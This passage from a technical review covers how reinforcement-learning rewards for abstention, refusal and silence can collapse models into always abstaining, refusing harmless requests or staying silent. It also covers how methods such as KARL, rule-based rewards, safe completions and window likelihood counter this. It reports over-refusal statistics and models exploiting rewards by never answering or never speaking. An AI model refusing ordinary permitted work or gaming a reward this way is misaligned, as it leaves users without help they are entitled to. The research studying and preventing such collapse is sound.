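Gao and colleagues applied the same ternary reward to Natural Questions, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy dropped early in all three runs, and with a batch size of 64 the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so there was no gradient that could undo the collapse.

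They blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These made up most of the groups that influenced abstention at the start of training, and each one reinforced abstaining. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, the push towards abstaining is the same size whenever abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. A developer who sees too much abstention therefore can't weaken this push by slightly lowering the reward for abstaining, and can remove it only by setting that reward equal to the reward for a wrong answer.

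KARL's reward depends on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the eight sampled responses is right, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention or wrong answer earns −1. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

This reward has an implicit threshold, which depends on the other responses in the group. If the other seven are all answers, each right with probability $q$, an abstention earns $2(1-q)^7 - 1$ on average and an answer earns $2q - 1$. Answering earns more once $q$ exceeds about 0.20, so KARL encourages answers that the ternary reward would discourage. In groups of four, the threshold rises to 0.32. This fits the experiments, in which reducing the group size from eight to four raised abstentions from 40.6% to 56.8%.

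But if the other seven responses are all abstentions, another abstention is certain to earn 1, so this reward can also favour abstaining on everything. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, which gives no credit for abstaining. In the second, every question uses KARL's reward. Without the right-or-wrong questions in the first stage, right answers fell from 42.7% to 36.0%. When the first stage used only right-or-wrong rewards, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because the model no longer sampled any abstentions.

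The ternary models in their main comparison did not collapse completely.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues describe the ternary models as too cautious. For Qwen, whether that is true depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the ternary model scores 6.8 and KARL 2.1, because KARL's extra answers were wrong more often than right. For Llama, KARL scores higher, at 26.0 to 23.4. An abstention rate of 83% can therefore be reasonable when questions are hard, and a high rate alone doesn't show that a model has collapsed.

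KARL also needs training questions that the model can't answer. When Llama was trained on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

### Other ways to give credit for abstaining

Some developers label unanswerable questions in advance and reward abstentions on them separately. Wei and colleagues tested this by sampling 256 responses to each training question before training. If none was right, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge, giving an abstention a reward of 1 and any other response −1. Adding these labels raised the CRAG truthfulness score from 20.8 to 27.4 with the right-or-wrong reward, but lowered it from 37.2 to 32.7 with the ternary reward, perhaps because the labels did not change as the model learned. KARL avoids that problem by using each group of responses to check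 again whether the model can answer the question.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but adjusts the advantage of abstentions. After the usual GRPO normalisation, it adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to each abstention's advantage, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, $\hat p$ is 1/6, and each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

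The adjustment changes sign at $\hat p = 0.5$, the ternary reward's threshold, so it strengthens the existing signal without moving the threshold. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises each abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. This also strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse.

Pan and colleagues apply the adjustment after normalisation because changing the reward itself lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. That change raised the group average on hard questions, which weakened the signal for rare right answers.

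The evidence for TIAR is thin. It had a higher F1 score than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, which include questions with false premises or missing information. F1 combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of warranted abstentions that it made. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Each result came from a single run of 20 training steps. Performance collapsed when the adjustment was multiplied by 0.3 but not by 0.5 or 1, which may be variation between runs.

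Abstentions can also earn as much as right answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no factual error in the response and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contains no error, so it earns 1. The threshold formula gives 1 for this reward, so answering earns less on average than abstaining unless the model is certain.

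Only the KL penalty then favours answering. Suppose that the reference model answers 90% of the time and that training can change only how often the model answers. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{-(1-q)/\beta}$, where $q$ is the model's chance of being right. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would answer 77% of the time when $q$ is 0.9, 14% when it is 0.6 and 0.3% when it is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would almost never answer in any of these cases. A developer who uses this reward therefore sets the answering threshold through $\beta$.

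### Why the KL penalty may not prevent collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a KL penalty may not stop a model from abstaining on everything. The penalty pulls the model towards the reference model, which answers most questions, but this pull can disappear just when the developer needs it.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question, and let $v$ be the corresponding logit, so that $p = \sigma(v)$. Let $v_0$ be the logit under the reference model, and write $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ for the average reward from answering. Leaving aside changes in the answers themselves, the objective $J$ for one question is $pm$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two choices. Its derivative is

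$$\frac{dJ}{dv} = p(1-p)\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both and approaches zero as the model stops answering. The reward term's contribution shrinks because the model rarely samples an answer that could earn a reward. The KL term's contribution shrinks because abstention already has nearly all the probability, so a small change in the logit hardly changes the policy's distance from the reference model. An entropy bonus's contribution shrinks in the same way.

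This shared factor slows learning but doesn't cause a collapse by itself. If every question had its own logit, training would settle at $v = v_0 + m/\beta$. For a small $\beta$, the model would then answer the questions with positive $m$ and abstain on the rest, which is what the threshold rule recommends. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold together for a collapse in the models they analyse:

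- Answering every question loses reward on average. For the three questions in the first table, in equal shares, the average is −1.38 with $\lambda = 4.5$, so the condition holds. With $\lambda = 1$ it is +0.13, so it doesn't.
- The questions share parameters. In the analysis, a bounded internal signal (a number between 0 and 1) and a common bias determine the logit for every question. When hard questions push the bias down, the model also answers fewer easy ones.
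- The model can choose to abstain during training.

We can estimate the speed of the collapse in the extreme case where all three questions share one logit. Suppose the model's probability of answering, $p$, starts at 88%. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the logit falls at a rate of about $1.38p$ once answers are rare, so $p$ shrinks like $1/(1.38t)$ over training time $t$. The average reward is $-1.38p$, or about $-1/t$, so it rises steadily towards zero as the model stops answering.

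With $\beta = 0.01$, the KL penalty would balance the reward only at a logit of about −136, where the model answers fewer than one question in $10^{58}$. Even after subtracting the KL penalty, abstaining on every question scores higher than the starting model for any $\beta$ below 0.57, and Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for $\beta$. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would keep the penalty pulling the logit back, but with $\beta = 0.01$ the model would still answer only about 0.6% of the time.

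With a single logit, the model can't distinguish between questions, so its best policy is to abstain on all of them. The models that Che and colleagues analyse can distinguish easy questions from hard ones to some extent, so they could do better than always abstaining. They still collapse, because training lowers the common bias faster than the model learns to use the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones. Once answers are rare, the weight on that signal grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the model can recover, but often not within a realistic training run. In a simulation where the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, the trained model answered none at the end.

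### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

GRPO adds a different problem once the model rarely answers. Suppose one response in a group of $G$ is an answer with reward $r$, and the others are abstentions with reward 0. The group's mean is $r/G$ and its standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

$$A = \frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \operatorname{sign}(r)\sqrt{G-1}.$$

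When a group of eight contains one answer and seven "I don't know" responses, normalising by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the answer's reward, $r$. A right answer gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and a wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{7}$, whether $\lambda$ is 1, 4.5 or 100. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected advantage is $(2q - 1)\sqrt{7}$, which is positive when $q$ is above 0.5. So a developer who chose $\lambda = 4.5$ to get a threshold of 0.82 gets a threshold of 0.5 when answers are rare.

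For example, with $\lambda = 4.5$, the model should abstain on the question it has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. GRPO pushes towards abstention while answers are common, but back towards answering when they become rare. If the question has its own logit, the two pushes balance at an answer rate on the order of $1/G$, so the rate depends on the group size $G$ and only slightly on the penalty.

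Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps $\lambda$ in the update, but the effects of the reward and the KL penalty still fade. Some systems discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. This doesn't prevent the collapse either, because the larger average update requires proportionately more samples. If only one in 1,000 responses is an answer, about 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions.

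### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's chance of being right was between 0.15 and 0.35 on 80% of the training mixture and at least 0.90 on the other 20%. With $\lambda = 4.5$, answering everything therefore lost reward, but answering the easy questions was still worthwhile.

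The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, for answering or abstaining, and abstaining ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model. They trained all the parameters with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so that normalisation could not have caused the result.

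The 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed in all three runs. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time on average.

The control repeated each run with the reward advantages of the hard questions set to zero and the same KL penalty and random numbers. The median probability on the easy questions was 1.000 at every check. The rewards on the hard questions therefore caused the collapse on the easy ones, through parameters that both share.

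The gradients also matched the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions had a norm of 0, and the KL penalty's gradient on the answering decision had a norm below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient had a norm of 108.

At the start, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control, the probability rose from 0.555 to 0.930 in the first ten steps and then to 1.000.

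The larger model then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. Its median probability of answering returned to about 1, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still rarely answered some easy questions. The theory predicts a late recovery, but the timing is very sensitive to the details of the run, and there was only one run at this size. A developer could not rely on this recovery, and a run of a few thousand steps would have ended with a model that answered almost nothing.

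These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real network, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers built the data mixtures to meet the first condition, both models came from one family, and abstaining always meant choosing a designated first token. A model that writes "I'm not sure, but it may be Canberra" has no single point at which it chooses between answering and abstaining. The proofs also don't cover an ordinary transformer that uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer.

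### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues consider their findings consistent with the successes of TruthRL and TIAR. Both use $\lambda = 1$, so GRPO changes nothing when it replaces the penalty with 1. Collapse also requires that the model lose reward by answering every question, and curated questions or retrieved documents may make the model accurate enough to avoid this. Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward doesn't rule out a collapse.

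TruthRL's results with retrieved documents fit this account. When Llama learned to answer nearly everything on CRAG, it was right 60.3% of the time, so answering everything would have earned a positive reward on average. The results without retrieval fit less well. Qwen trained with the right-or-wrong reward got only 35.3% right and 64.5% wrong, which would earn a negative reward on average at $\lambda = 1$. Yet Qwen trained with TruthRL still answered a third of the questions, most of them correctly. The first condition is therefore necessary for the predicted collapse but not sufficient, and Qwen's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones may have prevented the collapse.

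KARL's experiments also suggest that training settings matter. The ternary reward led to complete abstention at a batch size of 64 but produced a usable model in the main comparison. No one has yet shown which settings explain the difference.

A developer can at least check the first condition before training, by making the model answer every question in the training mixture and averaging the rewards. A negative average is a warning sign, and it may be common. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in 2025 with a score of 1, 0 or −1 per question, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Making the training questions easier or lowering $\lambda$ can make the average positive, although a lower $\lambda$ also allows more wrong answers.

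### Score a confidence report and abstain only at deployment

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. At deployment, the system shows the answer if $c$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and otherwise shows "I don't know".

The training reward has one part for correctness and one for honest confidence. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

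$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on correctness. The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q - c)$, so training moves the confidence towards the true chance of being right. Unlike the derivative for the choice to abstain, it doesn't vanish when the report is near zero. If a model with a 0.9 chance of being right reports 0.01, the derivative is 1.78.

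The weight $\alpha$ has to be greater than 1. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 20% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.84 on average. A model that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1, so training would reward getting worse at hard questions and reporting low confidence. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the first model earns 1.24 and the second still earns 1.

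The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mixture, again in three runs. Coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The starting coverage was low on questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time, so the main limit was its confidence estimate, not its knowledge. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and an average squared error of 0.05.

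A developer can also change the threshold without retraining. The same confidence reports could serve a quiz app with $\lambda = 1$ and a medical reference tool with $\lambda = 4.5$. But the score must stay informative across the whole range. When Che and colleagues made it constant below the deployment threshold in a simulation, that part of the range had no gradient and the learned confidence settled at the threshold. They also varied the strength of a penalty that kept the model's parameters near their starting values, and the constant score did not improve performance at any strength.

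In the language-model experiments, a small linear layer calculated the model's confidence from its internal state after the model had read the question, so the model did not state its confidence in words. Che and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Their method requires an automatic check of each answer. If a grader gives credit to vague or hedged text, the confidence score no longer rewards honest reports exactly.

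## Set the reward for refusals and silence

Unlike abstaining, refusing can be right even when the model knows the answer, if giving it would cause harm. The reward for a refusal therefore has to depend on the request as well as the response, so the simplest penalty, which depends only on the response, isn't enough.

### Why a penalty on harm favours refusing everything

Suppose a developer scores a response −1 if it contains harmful content and 0 otherwise. "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful, so it gets the highest possible score on every request.

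The table compares this penalty with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. In the harmful request, the user asks how to get into a stranger's email account. In the borderline one, they ask how criminals usually get into email accounts, and in the harmless one, they ask how to change their own password. The scores are illustrative.

| Reward | Request | Full answer | Safe part or alternative | Bare refusal |
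|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | Harmful | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty alone | Borderline | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty alone | Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness × safety | Harmful | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Helpfulness × safety | Borderline | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Helpfulness × safety | Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When training only penalises bad responses, no policy scores higher than refusing everything. Without grading errors, answering a harmless request and refusing it both earn 0, but errors make refusing score higher on average. For example, if the penalty is −1 and the grader wrongly flags 2% of answers about changing a password, answering earns −0.02 on average and refusing still earns 0.

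If the reward gives credit for helpful, safe content and the three requests are equally common, refusing everything averages 0.07 and answering everything averages 0.33. Choosing the best response to each request averages 0.70. Always giving the middle response averages 0.53, and its disadvantage shrinks as harmless requests become rarer. When only 2% of the training prompts are harmless, giving the middle response to all of those lowers the average reward by just 0.01, so the mix of prompts matters as well as the reward.

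### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes a reward that scores both unsafe answers and over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The paper assigns each kind of request one of three response types, none of which is partial help. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A soft refusal is more tailored. For example, if someone asks about methods of self-harm, the model acknowledges their distress but still declines. Full compliance applies even to some requests about harmful material, such as classifying a hateful text.

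For each response, a grader model estimated the probability that certain statements were true, such as "the response contains an apology", "the response is judgmental" or "the response complies". The total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the $\phi_i$ are mostly the grader's probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality to each prompt and fitted the weights so that better responses outscored worse ones by a margin. Each response type had its own rules. A refusal therefore scored well in reply to a request for malware and badly in reply to a request to summarise a news report about crime.

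They compared this method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training on that data plus human ratings of responses to safety-related prompts. Human evaluators produced the first two columns of results. The 790 WildChat prompts are real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

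| Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the unsafe answers with little extra over-refusal, but human ratings removed more of them. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based rewards because of an F1 score that weights unsafe answers and over-refusals equally. The model without any safety data also beats the one with human ratings on that score, by 95.8 to 91.7, so the score is a poor guide for a developer who considers unsafe answers much worse. The human evaluators were members of the research team, and the automated columns use the same kind of grader as the training reward.

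The human-ratings model in the table was a second attempt. The first had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless requests in its training data came with a badly rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety ratings caused this collapse even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Mu and colleagues fixed it by adding a badly rated refusal to every harmless request. A developer can check for this problem before training by comparing the reward model's average scores for answers and refusals on harmless requests.

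Their other experiments fit the payoff table. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts reduced one type of error but increased the other. When they dropped the helpfulness reward on safety-related prompts, over-refusal rose slightly. It also rose with smaller, less accurate graders, while safety stayed about the same.

### Safe completions

Rule-based rewards still required a decision about each request before the model answered it. That decision is unreliable when the request doesn't reveal the user's intent. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse harmful requests, gave full specifications for a fireworks ignition circuit when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give them when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

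Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scored the output instead. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing the task, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative. The safety score is 0 for a severe violation and takes intermediate values for minor ones.

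Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other. If the reward were $h + s$, a fully helpful but harmful answer would earn 1, the same as a safe but useless refusal. The product gives both 0, so a curt refusal earns more than a harmful answer only if it gets some credit for indirect help.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety also sets a threshold for answering in full, similar to the one for abstention. If a full answer has helpfulness 1 and a safe overview earns 0.7, the full answer earns more on average only when its expected safety score is above 0.7. A possible weakness is that a mild violation can score higher than a good refusal. For example, a full answer with $s = 0.5$ earns 0.5, while offering an alternative to the harmful request in the payoff table earns 0.4.

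Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each prompt. Safe-completion training led to safer responses than refusal training when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe responses when it was clearly harmless or malicious. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably less severe. One would expect this from a reward that tolerates minor violations, but no experiment isolated the cause.

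Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than 1 point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal and 3 to a refusal that offers a useful alternative. The training reward favoured the same style of refusal, which explains part of the larger gain.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The remaining comparisons in the last row were ties.

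| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Response is more helpful than its counterpart's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two models form a controlled comparison. GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so its advantage is weaker evidence that the reward helps. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the first two models were equally safe, and the one trained with safe completions scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness. None of these measures shows how often the new method still refuses harmless requests outright.

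The system cards that laboratories publish with new models often report both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

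A model can have a good average score and still fail often on one topic. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. It responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, slightly below Opus 4.6's 99.27%. Almost all of that difference came from requests about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. These figures compare whole models, so they can't show which reward caused a change.

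### When a silent model earns credit

A full-duplex model, which listens and speaks at the same time, can also give a non-answer by saying nothing. When a user talks over the model, it should stop if the user is interrupting and continue if the user is only showing attention with a backchannel, such as "uh-huh".

A developer might give the model a reward of 1 for being quiet two seconds after an interruption. A talkative model that stops for 70% of interruptions gets 0.7 on average, while a model that never speaks gets 1. A check for harmful or incorrect content won't flag the silent model, because silence contains neither.

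Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026), in *STEERDUPLEX*, gave credit for yielding only if the model was speaking before the interruption, so a silent model earned nothing for yielding. They also checked the audio for silence and added a reward for continuing to speak, with a target of four seconds.

In separate tests, they trained models with one kind of reward at a time and examined 96 sampled outputs from each. A higher interaction score means better conversational behaviour.

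| Reward | Empty outputs out of 96 | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the transcript | 47 | 0.055 |
| Match to a requested speaking style | 41 | 0.000 |
| Audio quality | 41 | 0.000 |
| Prompt response | 25 | 0.000 |
| All of these, plus interaction, instruction-following and safety | 4 | 0.371 |

Even the reward for content left nearly half the outputs empty, so a positive objective alone doesn't prevent silence. The tests compare rewards with each other, not with the model before training, so they don't show how many of the empty outputs each reward caused. Tyagi and colleagues warn against concluding that every part of the combined reward is necessary.

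The main model, trained with the speaking requirement and the other safeguards, responded correctly after 82.5% of interruptions, up from 72.5% before reinforcement learning. It continued through 80.6% of backchannels, up from 71.4%. The researchers did not test the speaking requirement by itself. Further training raised the model's reward for handling interruptions from 0.45 to 0.79 but made it worse at continuing through backchannels, after which it kept talking for 2.0 seconds instead of 3.2.

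### Talking when silence is right

Training can also cause the opposite error. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, rewarded models for stopping within two seconds of an interruption and for continuing to talk when the user gave a backchannel such as "mm-hm". In a separate test, the user asked one question and then stayed silent for 100 seconds. The table shows the results for one open model, Lychee-FD.

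| Training | Stops for interruptions | Stops for backchannels | Talks into the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 50.5% | 2.5% |
| GRPO, whole response | 61.3% | 0.3% | 100% |
| GRPO, only decisions made while speaking | 73.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GRPO, only decisions in the two-second window | 66.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Window likelihood | 95.9% | 12.8% | 0% |

After ordinary GRPO, the model started new turns in every dialogue, sometimes answering questions the user had never asked. The reward concerned only the two-second window, but GRPO also applied advantages to decisions outside it, such as when to start talking. Restricting the advantage to decisions made while speaking removed the problem on Lychee-FD without changing the reward.

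Even with the restriction, GRPO reduced one kind of stopping error while increasing the other. It made Lychee-FD less likely to stop for anything, which nearly eliminated false stops but also made it talk over more interruptions. This resembles a safety method that reduces over-refusal by making the model more likely to answer everything.

Hu and colleagues' own method, window likelihood, calculates the reward from the model's probabilities instead of sampling outcomes. If the model makes $K$ decisions in the window and stops at decision $k$ with probability $p_k$, provided that it has not already stopped, the probability that it stops at some point is

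$$S = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k).$$

With five decisions and a 10% chance of stopping at each, $S$ is 0.41. The loss is $-\log S$ for an interruption and $-\log(1-S)$ for a backchannel.

The logarithm matters most when the model is nearly always wrong. If $S$ is 0.02 on an interruption, a GRPO group of 16 contains both outcomes only 28% of the time, and the other groups provide no gradient. Even calculating the expected reward exactly would give only a small gradient. With one decision in the window, its gradient with respect to the logit is $S(1-S)$, or about 0.02. This is the same vanishing factor that made universal abstention hard to undo. The gradient of $-\log S$ has size $1-S$, or 0.98.

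Window likelihood reduced both stopping errors on all four models that Hu and colleagues trained. But it also used more varied training examples than GRPO did and added losses for timing, and each GRPO configuration was run only once, with untuned settings. The comparison between the GRPO versions is cleaner because they differ only in where the advantage applies.

Some models talked into the silence before this training. BayLing did so in every dialogue, both before training and after every version of GRPO, but not after window likelihood, which for this model included a loss on when to start speaking. Freeze-Omni never talked into the silence after GRPO restricted to the window, but it had also answered only six of the 40 opening questions. GRPO discarded training samples in which the model wasn't speaking when the user cut in, so those samples did not directly penalise silence.

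### Waiting for the whole question

A speech model that reasons while it listens can also wait too long. In *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide every half second whether to wait or write a short note about what it had heard. The model answered only after the user finished speaking.

They argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages the model to wait until the question ends, because it can still do all its reasoning then. The answer may be just as accurate, but the user waits longer for it. Rewarding only speed can produce premature answers or empty notes. Their reward therefore combines correctness with several other terms. One of these credits notes written when relevant information arrives and penalises missed or irrelevant notes. A response in an invalid format, such as an answer given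 before the question ends, gets no credit for being correct.

On spoken reasoning questions, the model trained with all the reward terms answered 70.3% correctly, compared with 67.6% for the original model, and its reasoning after the question ended was 14% shorter. On 186 questions recorded by people, supervised fine-tuning alone gave the highest accuracy. These results support the combined reward, but the claim that models would otherwise wait throughout is an argument for the design and was not measured here.

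### A rule for each non-answer

For each type of non-answer, the developer should state when it is correct, reward it only then, and include training prompts where it is wrong. The threshold for "I don't know" already follows this rule. The table applies it to the other non-answers.

| Non-answer | Reward it when | Also train on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No useful part of the request is safe to fulfil | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Tested: badly rated refusals ended the refusal of every harmless request |
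| Partial answer | Part of the requested content is safe | Requests that deserve a full answer | Tested against refusal training, without an over-refusal rate |
| Stopping mid-speech | The model was speaking and the user interrupts | Backchannels | Tested as part of a combined reward; the speaking requirement was not isolated |
| Silence after an answer | The user has said nothing new | New questions that follow a pause | Tested: restricting credit to speaking decisions ended the unwanted talking on Lychee-FD; training on questions after a pause is untested |
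| Waiting | Important information is still to come | Questions in which useful information arrives early | Combined reward tested; the risk of constant waiting is a design argument |

Refusals need examples in both directions, since DPO on pairs of two refusals made models refuse unsafe requests less often.

As with abstention, the developer can average rewards over the training mixture to check whether constant refusal or silence would score higher than the starting model's responses. If either would, the developer should change the reward or add more prompts where that non-answer is wrong.

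## Detect a collapse during the run and respond to it

Averaging the rewards before training can show that a constant non-answer would score well, but not how a particular run will change the model, so a developer also needs to take measurements during the run. Training software usually plots the loss and the mean reward, but these aren't enough, because both can improve while the model gets worse.

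### Why the loss and the reward can improve

The DPO loss can improve during likelihood displacement, and GRPO's loss is even less informative. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the loss starts near zero on every new batch, whether the responses are good or bad.

The mean reward measures how often sampled responses pass the grader's check. In the abstention runs that Che and colleagues analysed, it rose as the model stopped answering. It can also rise because more answers are right, even as a typical correct response becomes less likely. Suppose a search agent solves a question by one route 40% of the time and otherwise fails. Later it succeeds 60% of the time, but by 20 different routes with a probability of 3% each. The mean reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while the log-probability of a typical correct response falls from −0.9 to −3.5. This variety isn't harmful in itself, but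 if the model's confidence keeps falling, it can end up sampling tokens that make no sense.

### A collapse in three phases

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed this process in models that answer factual questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, searches again if necessary, and answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without prior instruction tuning, using GRPO with clipping and a small KL penalty. All four collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

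In the run examined most closely, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed almost constant while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined slowly, while the reward kept rising and the gradient norm, which measures the size of the update signal, remained stable. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply and the gradient norm grew until it exploded. The reward started to fall shortly before the explosion, long after the likelihood had begun to decline.

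Deng and colleagues blame the collapse on penalties for steps that correct and wrong attempts share. By training step 140, the first query in about 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt, yet GRPO penalised it. In one pair, both attempts ran nearly the same search for the winner of Australia's 2015 rugby league final. The one that answered "North Queensland Cowboys" was rewarded, while the one that answered "North Queensland" was penalised.

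The damage then compounds, because the gradient on a penalised token is larger when the token is improbable. As the model loses confidence, each penalty disturbs similar correct responses more, which lowers confidence further. To measure this, Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to the model for each question in a set and checked whether the correct responses became less likely. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions.

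Entropy also rose sharply in this last phase, but response length and the number of valid searches hardly changed. Someone watching only for long outputs or missing searches would not have noticed the problem.

### A term that protects likely responses

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a cost when a response that GRPO does not penalise becomes less likely. For token $k$ of action $a$ (a query or an answer, with any reasoning before it), let $d_{a,k}$ be its log-probability under the policy that generated the batch minus its current log-probability. The extra loss is

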